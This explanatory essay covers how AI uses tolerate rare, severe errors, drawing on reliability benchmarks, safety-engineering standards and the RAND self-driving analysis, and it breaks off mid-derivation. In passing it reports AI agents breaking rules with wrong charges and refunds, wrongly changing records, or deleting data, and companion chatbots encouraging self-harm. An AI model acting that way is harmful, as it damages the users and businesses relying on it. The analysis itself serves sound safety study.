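# Sorting uses of AI by how well they tolerate rare, severe errors

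## What does it mean for a use of AI to tolerate rare, severe errors?

Tail tolerance is the highest rate of severe errors at which the benefits of a use of AI still match or exceed its harms. A severe error is one whose harm is very large or permanent, such as a death or the loss of a company's data. Statisticians call the rare, most harmful end of a range of outcomes the "tail". Anyone who decides where to deploy an AI system makes a judgment about tail tolerance, usually without using the term. Noam Shazeer made an unusually clear one in September 2023.

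Character.AI's users chat with AI-generated characters. In Shazeer and Wang's *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023), Shazeer, then the company's chief executive, told Sarah Wang of the venture capital firm a16z why it was building friends before doctors. He said an AI doctor would be slow to launch because its makers would have to be extremely careful about false information, while a friend could launch quickly: "It's just entertainment, it makes things up. That's a feature." When Wang remarked that self-driving cars face a different standard, Shazeer asked what standard anyone applies to a comic book. Families' lawsuits later tested that judgment, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

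Shazeer's argument is a low-stakes framing, meaning a judgment made before release that errors in a given use cannot do serious harm. It is based on one kind of error, false statements, and Shazeer had a point about those in fiction. But the company already knew of other kinds. Five months earlier, on the No Priors podcast episode *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), Shazeer agreed that users should take whatever a character says as fiction, then mentioned filters to stop characters from encouraging people to hurt themselves or others. Shazeer added that many users were lonely or troubled, and that somebody might post that a video-game character was their new therapist. Unlike a comic book, which may also have troubled readers, a chatbot character replies to what they say.

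### What an error rate leaves out

A system's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong, and its average accuracy is the share that are correct. A translation program that gets 5 sentences in 1,000 wrong has an error rate of 0.5% and an average accuracy of 99.5%. Both figures count every error equally.

Severity is how much harm an error does. A mistranslated menu can bring a diner the wrong soup, while a mistranslated allergy warning can kill. Errors by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, also vary in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accuracy score does not distinguish a harmless formatting mistake from the deletion of files.

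Exposure is the number of occasions on which an error could occur, such as the conversations a chatbot holds in a year. A developer may test a system on thousands or even millions of inputs, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes, and the system may receive billions after release. According to Wang, Character.AI users sent more than 20 billion messages in 2023. Suppose one message in ten million drew a severely harmful reply. That would make more than 2,000 such replies, and the average accuracy would still round to 100%.

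Reversibility is whether, and how easily, an error's effects can be undone. A deleted file can be restored in minutes if there is a backup, but may be lost for good if there isn't. Most actions by AI agents seem to be reversible. Anthropic studied millions of interactions in which agents used tools, and only about 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. Exposure also matters here, because at that rate a million actions would include about 8,000 that appear irreversible.

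Detectability is how likely it is that someone notices an error before it does harm. A crashed program is obvious at once, while an invented legal citation looks like a real one. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 public incidents by how they were discovered. Nineteen were "silent", meaning that no alert fired and the failure surfaced only through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The median time to discovery was 2 hours for failures of computing infrastructure and 720 hours (30 days) for failures in the tests meant to measure quality. The incidents came largely from court documents, regulatory filings and press reports, so they overrepresent serious harm and cannot show what share of all AI errors are silent. They do show that a serious failure can continue for weeks without triggering an alert.

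Errors are correlated when they occur together, for instance because many users rely on the same model. If 1,000 clinics each have a system that fails on one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, about one clinic has trouble on a typical day and its neighbours can cover for it. If all the clinics instead run one model that fails everywhere at once, the error rate is the same, but every clinic is down on one day in 1,000 and none are down on the other 999.

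Correlation also weakens backups. If a model errs on 1% of cases, and a second model that checks it errs independently on 1%, both are wrong on one case in 10,000. If they err on the same cases, both are wrong on one in 100. The evidence suggests that real models sit some way towards the bad end:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks among the wrong options. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.
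- On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports, though some of the answers may have leaked into the models' training data.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats a difference in provider as weak evidence that two models will fail independently. Researchers dispute how much of the agreement between models is excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the answer depends on the baseline, because two unrelated models will also agree a good deal if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The choice of baseline matters for explaining the correlation, but it matters much less to a hospital that has bought a second model as a safeguard, because a model that fails on the same hard cases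 as the first is a poor safeguard whatever the reason.

Two uses of AI can have the same error rate but differ in other ways. The two uses in this table are invented, and each is wrong once in 1,000 outputs.

| | Suggesting titles for office memos | Converting drug doses between units |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A confusing title | An overdose |
| Exposure | 200 a day in one office: an error every five days | 50,000 a day across a hospital group: 50 errors a day |
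| Reversibility | Someone retypes the title | None, once the patient has taken the drug |
| Detectability | The writer sees it immediately | A wrong dose looks like any other number |
| Correlated errors | One memo at a time | Every hospital makes the same mistake with the same drug |

Every property in the table counts against the dose converter, but real uses are more mixed. If a pharmacist checked each dose, only the detectability row would change. This is why the same kind of failure can call for quite different controls in two deployments, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues.

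Bajaj tries to quantify this tolerance by giving each use a failure budget, a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests: 1 for decisions such as credit and medical triage, 5 for customer-facing chatbots, 20 for internal tools such as document summaries, and 100 for experiments. Failures are weighted by severity, but only modestly, from 0.5 for a low-severity failure to 3 for a critical one. A medical triage assistant could therefore have 33 critical failures in 100,000 requests and stay within the strictest budget.

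A severity-weighted error budget is still an average, with somewhat heavier weights on the bad cases, so it can count as healthy despite a critical failure. In Bajaj's example, one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 credit requests should use up 5% of the budget by Bajaj's formula, which counts as healthy. The worked table gives 50% and a warning because of an arithmetic error. A use of AI in which a critical failure means a death needs a separate limit on critical failures.

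### The march of nines

Low error rates take a lot of work to reach. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called progress in fields that need them a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second, 99.9% is the third, and so on, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." Karpathy recalled taking a flawless ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thinking the technology was very close. Five years of work at Tesla then added two or three nines, with more still to go.

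Simple arithmetic shows why demonstrations mislead. Over 10,000 tasks, a system with 90% accuracy fails 1,000 times, one with 99% fails 100 times and one with 99.9% fails 10 times. The step from 90% to 99% adds 9 percentage points to average accuracy, and the step from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9. If Karpathy is right that each step takes the same amount of work, a team that watches only average accuracy will see almost no gain from its later work, even though each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures.

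The gap Karpathy describes between demonstration and product is widest where failures are severe, as in driving. Many jobs don't carry that risk, and only some software does. Karpathy exempted "vibe coding", casual programming in which a person lets a model write the code and hardly reads it, but put production software in the same class as driving, or worse, because one mistake can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that a human driver has an accident perhaps once in seven years, but a coding agent writes code constantly and would produce seven years' worth of output far sooner.

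Patel also doubted the analogy with self-driving cars. He argued that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have, so moving a model into a new field might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy was not persuaded, because he thought the models still had many gaps, but he conceded that anything purely digital is far easier to change than a machine on a road.

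The march of nines is one engineer's rule of thumb, and his "two or three nines" is from memory. Rabanser and colleagues offer a partial check. They ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. That fits Karpathy's picture, but their reliability score covers only consistency between runs, robustness to small changes and how well a model's confidence matches its results. It leaves out harmful rule-breaking, which they scored separately and which was markedly rarer in the newest models. The nines also cover failures of every size, so a system can gain a nine by fixing trivial mistakes while its severe errors stay as frequent as before.

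### Four ways to sort uses

People who make or study decisions about deploying AI have four main ways to sort uses by whether the decision should depend on rare, severe errors instead of average accuracy. The same product can be classed as safe under one and dangerous under another.

According to Bajaj, the dominant practice is to sort by average performance, which means comparing benchmark scores and choosing the model with the higher one. Critics tend to underrate the advantages of this practice. A team can measure an average with modest testing, and an average gives a system credit for all the ordinary mistakes it prevents. But averages work less well when a few failures cause most of the harm. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for how to account for the costs of AI deployments, includes the price of failures in the average, but concedes that nobody can price the consequences of some kinds of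 failure.

Law mostly sorts AI systems into categories by the activity they take part in. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a high-risk class, to which Bajaj matched the strictest failure budget. A company can look up its category before it has tested anything, but the categories don't include error rates. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, whereas American aviation has a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bajaj inferred the figure of 1 in 1,000 from banking and consumer-protection practice.

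Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without a person's approval. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but they argue that it is unacceptable where its output is the final action. According to Anthropic figures reported by Latent Space, about 73% of agents' tool calls appear to have a human in the loop, so this rule would allow lower reliability for most of that use. Whether it should depends on how well people catch errors they rarely see. The rule is also hard to apply to a companion chatbot, which may take no action in the world but whose replies all reach the user without anyone checking them first.

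Sorting by worst errors means asking what the most harmful plausible failure is in each use, and how often that use can tolerate it. Rabanser and colleagues also partly do this. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and is catastrophic in the other 1%, and they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. Shazeer also sorted by worst errors, and false information was the worst one considered. So somebody has to list the possible failures before release, and ordinary testing may add little to that list. The customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used has 26 tasks, and each model attempted each task five times under standard conditions. A failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1.3% chance of appearing in a model's 130 attempts.

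## When is average accuracy enough, and when does it mislead?

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI systems that check contracts. System A makes a mistake on 5% of contracts, and each mistake costs $10 in clerk time to fix. System B makes a mistake on 1%. Almost all of B's mistakes also cost $10, but on one contract in 10,000 it misses a clause that costs the company $1 million. A buyer who compares average accuracy will choose B, because it is 99% accurate and A is 95% accurate.

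B would be the more expensive choice, because its errors cost about 200 times as much as A's on average. Expected loss is the average cost of errors per use, found by multiplying the probability of each kind of error by its cost and adding the results. A has a 5% chance of a $10 error, so its expected loss is $0.50 per contract. B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million error, which comes to $100 per contract, and its small mistakes add another $0.10.

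Ordinary testing will probably miss B's costly error. A trial on 1,000 contracts has only about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.9999^1,000). Without it, B makes about ten small mistakes and its expected loss looks like $0.10, a fifth of A's. If the costly error does turn up, the estimate jumps to about $1,000, ten times too high, so no trial of this size can produce an estimate near the correct $100.

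Accuracy ranks the systems incorrectly because it counts a $10 error and a $1 million error as one error each. Averaging isn't the cause, since the $100 figure is also an average and ranks them correctly. If every error cost about the same, accuracy and expected loss would rank the systems in the same order, and the buyer could safely use accuracy.

### Low-stakes decisions

Errors never do exactly the same amount of harm, so a buyer needs to know how much variation is tolerable. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much. Average behaviour matters instead, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

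When each bad decision does little harm, average performance plus continued retraining is enough. Developers don't have to foresee every tricky case, because they can train on the cases that arise. When the cases change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects the errors before the harm adds up.

In Christiano's formal version, ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can change the outcome, k is the number of decisions made before the developers can train on a given decision's results, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, to no more than about ρk√T. This limits the average shortfall per decision to about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system keeps running. Ignoring a constant factor that the formula omits, a ρ of $10 and a k of 100 give a limit of about $1 per decision after a million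 decisions and 10 cents after 100 million. With a ρ of $1 million and the same k, the limit after a million decisions is about $100,000 per decision, which is too high to be reassuring.

Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for simple models. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but concedes that there is no proof. Retraining corrects only the errors that someone notices, and Bajaj's incidents included failures that went unnoticed for weeks. Developers must also be rewarding the right thing. Christiano warns that a world in which each decision is small can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

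Christiano wanted to isolate a research problem, not to classify products, but the definition suggests two questions to ask about a product: how much harm can a single output do, and how many outputs will users receive before the developers can find and fix a problem? Shazeer did not answer either question when he compared chatbots with comic books.

### When expected loss is not enough

A large company may be able to absorb a $1 million error, but a small one may not. Suppose each contract that System B checks is worth $200 to a firm, or about $100 after subtracting the expected loss from errors. A firm with $500,000 in the bank has to process 2,500 contracts before it has the $1 million it needs to survive the error, and there is about a 22% chance that the error comes first. B is profitable on average across many such firms, but a firm that goes bankrupt can't recover its loss through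 later contracts, which is called the problem of ruin.

Permanent harm raises a different difficulty. Money can make up for a wasted afternoon but not for a death, and a system's worst errors often hurt people other than those who benefit from it. Anyone who subtracts a death from many small savings is assuming that the exchange is acceptable. Christiano's remedy also fails when the harm is permanent, because retraining the system after a fatal mistake helps later patients but not the one who died.

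Correlated errors don't change the expected loss, but they make extreme losses far more likely. If 1,000 firms each check one contract with System B, their combined expected loss is about $100,000. If the errors are independent, more than three firms will almost never lose $1 million each. If B makes the same mistake everywhere, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that every firm loses $1 million, for a total of $1 billion. An insurer with $10 million in reserve could cover the losses from independent errors, but a $1 billion loss would bankrupt it.

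Copies of one model tend to fail together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents that ran on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A standard formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), gives the same number. Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.68 in the paper's separate runs of single agents. The ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone.

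Losses can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but still account for much of the total. Suppose losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, with a $100 loss on one use in 100, a $1,000 loss on one in 1,000, and so on. Each size of loss then adds $1 to the expected loss per use, which comes to $5 if the largest possible loss is $1 million and $8 if it is $1 billion. If losses ten times as large are only five times as rare, each size adds twice as much as the one before, and the expected loss depends mostly on the largest loss the analyst thought to include.

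All of this arithmetic assumes that somebody knows what the severe errors are and how often they happen. Researchers are developing ways to estimate probabilities that are too small for direct testing:

- *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the chance that each test question draws a particular harmful answer. It uses the highest of those chances to forecast what will happen over the much larger number of questions that users ask.
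- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity so that harmful outputs become common enough to sample, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.
- The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) moves in stages towards prompts that draw worse and worse behaviour, and combines the probabilities of the stages.

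These methods extend the reach of testing, but a tester still has to name a behaviour before estimating its rate.

### Measuring the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a common way to summarise the worst losses. It builds on value at risk, which at the 95% level is the smallest amount that losses do not exceed in at least 95% of uses. CVaR at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of uses. *SHARP* (2026), a method for scoring social harms by language models, compares models mainly by their average on the worst 5% of prompts.

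CVaR can distinguish between systems with the same expected loss. For example, one system loses $10 on every use, while another loses $1,000 on one use out of 100 and nothing on the rest. Both have an expected loss of $10 per use. CVaR here is the average loss over the worst five uses out of 100. It is $10 for the first system and $200 for the second, because the second system's worst five uses include one $1,000 loss and four uses with no loss.

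The same calculation for the two contract checkers gives these figures. The last column shows what a buyer would see after a typical 1,000-contract trial in which B's costly error did not occur.

| | System A | System B | System B in a trial that misses the costly error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Expected loss | $0.50 | $100 | $0.10 |
| Value at risk, 95% level | $0 | $0 | $0 |
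| CVaR, 95% level | $10 | $2,002 | $2 |
| CVaR, 99.9% level | $10 | $100,009 | $10 |

Value at risk is zero for both systems because both get at least 95% of contracts right, so a manager who relied on it would see no danger in either. CVaR does show that B is riskier, but its size depends heavily on the level. At 95%, it averages each million-dollar error with 499 other contracts that went far better. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model whose caution users can adjust by choosing a CVaR level, but leaves open how to choose the level for a particular use.

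The last column shows the more serious problem. If the trial misses the severe error, B looks better on CVaR at the 95% level, just as it does on accuracy, because neither measure can account for an error that isn't in the data.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Average accuracy also leaves out whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents both score 60% on 100 tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 60 tasks and fails on the other 40, while the second has a 60% chance of success on every task. Over five attempts, the predictable agent succeeds every time on 60 tasks, and the erratic one does so on about 8. But the erratic agent succeeds at least once on about 99 tasks, so it looks better to anyone who can retry and check the results. A company can give the predictable agent only the 60 tasks it handles.

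Rabanser and colleagues built their experiment around differences like this. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as web research and work with files. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates airline customer service, and the team kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors. The team ran every task five times under the same conditions, and also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. It asked the agents how confident they were and had another model check records of the runs for broken rules. From these results, it calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

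| | What the metrics measure | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same result, kinds of action, order of actions and cost | Little improvement, and smaller models often match or beat larger ones |
| Robustness (3) | Whether accuracy survives tool faults, new formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope well with faults and formats, but rewording still trips up many |
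| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matches the overall success rate much better. On GAIA, agents are no better at telling which tasks they will fail |
| Safety (2) | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how harmful the violations are | Far fewer violations, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common kind |

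The Princeton team's main finding, a slight overall gain in reliability, comes mostly from τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to the team's public scoreboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Across all 15 models there, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

That range is narrow partly because of how the score works. For each task, the team calculates consistency of results as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five gets 1, while one that succeeds on four gets 0.36. The least accurate model on the scoreboard therefore scores 0.80 for consistency of results, close to the most accurate model's 0.85. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, had little room to rise because every model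 already scored between 0.84 and 0.99. The separate trends in the table are more informative than the headline result.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score so that averaging doesn't hide a rare catastrophe, but their safety score is itself an average. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation on 4%. The researchers also report violations by level of severity, which is more useful than the score for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

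Several studies have since tested newer models, and most of them give a better picture of consistency. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated business tasks and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks correctly all 20 times. An agent with a 66.5% chance of success on every task would almost never succeed 20 times out of 20, so Opus 5 must be failing largely on the same tasks, which makes it easier to manage. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded on 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks correctly every time. The two models differ by about 9 points in average accuracy, but by about 30 points in the share of tasks a business could count on them to do correctly.

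In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of software calls, the leading models' rate of success on all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average success rate. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was 26.3 points. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five of six benchmarks, all but a medical one. But they counted a run as a success if any one of its many submissions was correct, so the finding may not carry over to tasks where an agent can't retry, such as issuing a customer's refund.

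*Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, by the data company Toloka, compares two consecutive Anthropic models on office tasks. Of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved on some runs and failed on others, Claude Fable 5 solved 45% every time. It reliably solved only 7% of the tasks that Opus 4.8 consistently failed. Toloka sells evaluations, so it has an interest in finding problems that a new model won't fix, but its result fits the others in that upgrades seem to remove erratic failures faster than systematic ones.

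Li and colleagues' results also suggest that average accuracy can understate progress on severe errors. OpenAI's older o3-pro failed 81% of attempts, and in 28% of those failures it changed a record incorrectly, for instance by updating the wrong one. Opus 5 failed 33.5% of attempts, and only 2% of its failures were of that kind. Wrong changes fell from about 22% of all attempts to under 1%, a much steeper drop than in failures overall. Not every wrong change is severe. The true figures may also be higher, because the researchers assigned each failure a single main type.

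Averages can also hide instability that matters to individual users. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that repeating the tests changed each model's average score very little, because tasks that got worse cancelled out tasks that got better. But one model passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, and only 12 of those every time. On the coding tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once (47 against 36), but Astra solved more on all five runs (15 against 9). A user who gets only one attempt may still prefer Astra despite its lower average.

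A test can also be much tidier than the conditions in which people will use the system. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared success on clean tasks with success on versions with hazards added. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Most of the loss came from tasks that a model could no longer solve on any attempt, rather than from inconsistency between attempts. Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks and first on the hazardous ones. The robustness tests by Rabanser and colleagues, in which most models did well, were probably too gentle, and the team says its tests covered only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

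These extra measurements are still needed because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that better models might make the measurements unnecessary, since reliability could come with capability. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but call the argument "practically vacuous" because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

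Newer results on consistency support the objection more than the reply suggests, since the most capable models now often repeat their successes. But their rare failures can still be severe. An agent with 99.99% accuracy can make System B's million-dollar error every time it fails. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) therefore argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that benchmarks should report severity and the tail as well as means.

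### The cost of waiting for fewer errors

Road safety is the best argument for judging AI by its average benefit. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If everyone used a self-driving car that caused 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 3,700 fewer people would die each year. The car would still kill people, and each of those deaths might make the news. But a regulator who kept it off the road because of its worst errors would be accepting a larger number of deaths caused by human drivers.

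In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American policy institute RAND compared allowing self-driving cars to go on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios that varied how quickly the cars improved and how quickly people bought them. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most.

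RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one pair of scenarios. If cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020 and become 90% safer by 2035, they save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, buyers adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about half a million fewer.

A strong objection to any rule that looks only at the worst thing a machine might do is that existing practices also cause severe errors, which aren't acceptable just because people are used to them. When a technology would replace a dangerous activity, rejecting it because it sometimes makes severe errors can lead to more of them overall.

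But the calculation depends on knowing that the car really is 10% safer. RAND concedes that there was no accepted way to establish this, and the next section explains how much driving it would take. If the cars turned out to be 10% more dangerous and everyone used them, about 3,700 more people would die each year, as many as 10% safer cars would save.

The benefit of early release also depends partly on the assumption that the cars learn from driving on public roads. If developers could achieve most of the improvement in simulators or with small supervised fleets, the wait might be much shorter than 20 years and lead to far fewer deaths.

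Kalra warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. As a rough estimate, if everyone used the cars, a 10% safer car would save about 3,700 lives a year and a 90% safer car about 33,300. A backlash that kept the 90% safer cars off the road for one year would therefore cancel nine years of benefit from the 10% safer ones.

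The number of lives saved is also the same whether the remaining deaths are spread over a year or happen in one afternoon. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but a faulty software update could affect a whole fleet at once. A regulator could reasonably accept cars that are 10% safer on average and still insist on gradual updates and a way to stop the fleet.

Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said that neither the spouse nor the companies involved had influenced the work. The report's basic arithmetic is easy to check, and its assumptions about measurement, learning and backlash deserve more scrutiny than the motive behind it.

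The argument works best when the benefit and the harm are of the same kind, as deaths prevented and deaths caused are in driving. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that gives millions of people some enjoyment and contributes to a few deaths, because only the harm is measured in lives, unless the chatbot also saves some. Anyone who applies the argument to another product has to show what the product replaces and how many people are already being harmed without it.

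## How do safety engineers set failure limits, and can an AI system be shown to meet them?

Safety engineers first ask how much harm a failure would do, then work out how often they can allow it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm happens and how bad it is, and "tolerable risk" as the level that society accepts in a particular setting. Tail tolerance is the same idea limited to severe errors. The accepted level changes with purpose and time. An airline and an air force may tolerate different risks in the same aircraft, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than a passenger would today.

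### From severity to a permitted rate

The best-known limits come from aviation. Regulators sort failures of an aircraft's systems by their effects and give each class a maximum average rate. A "major" failure, which may injure people or add a lot to the crew's workload, is allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure, which may kill a few people, is allowed at most once in 10 million hours, and a "catastrophic" failure, which usually destroys the aircraft, at most once in a billion hours.

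Regulators worked out the billion-hour figure from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. This suggested a limit of one per 10 million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that total, or one failure per billion hours.

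Each step up in severity cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of 100. In Bajaj's failure budget for AI, a critical failure counts only six times as much as a low-severity one. Aviation rules also forbid any design in which a single failure, however unlikely, would cause a catastrophe. An AI agent that can delete a company's database and all its backups with one command would violate that principle, however low its error rate.

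Other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls as one of SIL 4. The standard sets one group of failure limits for safety functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions needed more often or continuously.

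| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ (up to 1 in 10) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² (up to 1 in 100) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ (up to 1 in 1,000) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ (up to 1 in 10,000) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ (up to 1 in 100 million) |

The two columns describe roughly the same danger, because a year has about 10,000 hours. If a shutdown system is needed once a year and fails one time in 10,000, a dangerous event happens about once per 100 million hours. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, which matches neither column.

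The per-demand figures are easy to misuse for AI. Suppose a medical chatbot answers a million questions a day and its maker promises "SIL 4 reliability", meaning at most one dangerous answer in 10,000. That would allow 100 dangerous answers a day. The figure is strict for an emergency valve only because the valve is so rarely needed.

Carmakers use a different scheme, ISO 26262, which scores each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and here means the share of time a car spends in the risky situation. Controllability is 1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm and 3 if fewer than 90% could. The standard combines the scores in a table that gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 puts the hazard in class D, the strictest; 9 puts it in C, 8 in B and 7 in A. Hazards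 with lower totals need only ordinary quality control.

A driver-assistance system might brake hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there. The crash could kill (severity 3), cars spend a lot of time on motorways (exposure 4), and the driver behind has little chance to react (controllability 3), so this is a class D hazard. If the designers limit the braking so that at least 99% of drivers behind can avoid harm, controllability falls to 1 and the hazard drops to class B. A company that relies on its staff to catch an AI system's mistakes makes a similar claim, usually without evidence that 99% of staff would succeed.

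The numerical limits in these standards apply mainly to hardware, whose failure rates engineers can measure. Software fails because its design handles an input wrongly, not because it wears out, so at higher levels the standards require more careful development, such as tracing every requirement to the code that carries it out. A neural network has no line of code for "stop for pedestrians", so engineers can't trace that requirement. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that work as designed but encounter situations they can't handle, which is closer to how AI systems fail.

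### Listing the failures first

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the standard way to list what could go wrong in a system. For each part, a team writes down how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next and how anyone would notice.

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI. In one of their examples, an assistant for maintenance technicians retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong even though no component has obviously broken. A short analysis of such an assistant might look like this, with invented scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

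| Failure | Cause | Effect | Warning sign | Control | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents an old procedure as current | The document store still holds old manuals | Technician tightens a part incorrectly | Revision number is out of date | Search only current manuals | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 |
| Invents a step | The model fills a gap in the manual | Technician disables a safety device | The step has no source | Block steps without a source | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 |
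| Leaves out a part number | The summary is too short | Ten-minute delay | Technician can't order the part | Fixed answer format | 3 × 8 × 5 = 120 |

Engineers traditionally multiplied the three scores and dealt with the highest product first. Here that would put a ten-minute delay ahead of a disabled safety device. Like an average, the product could hide severe failures. The car industry's 2019 handbook on FMEA dropped it for this kind of reason and replaced it with a table that gives severity the most weight.

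The analysis also covers only the failures the team thinks of. Pan and colleagues try to widen it by asking about failures at four levels: the model and its data, the agent's cycle of planning and checking its work, actions the agent had no permission to take, and the way several agents or people work together. A team that looked only at the model might never ask who removes old manuals from the store.

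### The rule of three

Once a team has named a failure, it can test how often that failure happens. A test with no failures is the difficult case, because it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its uses, independently each time. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester with a clean record can ask how high p could be before that record became implausible. By convention, the cut-off is the p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

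(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

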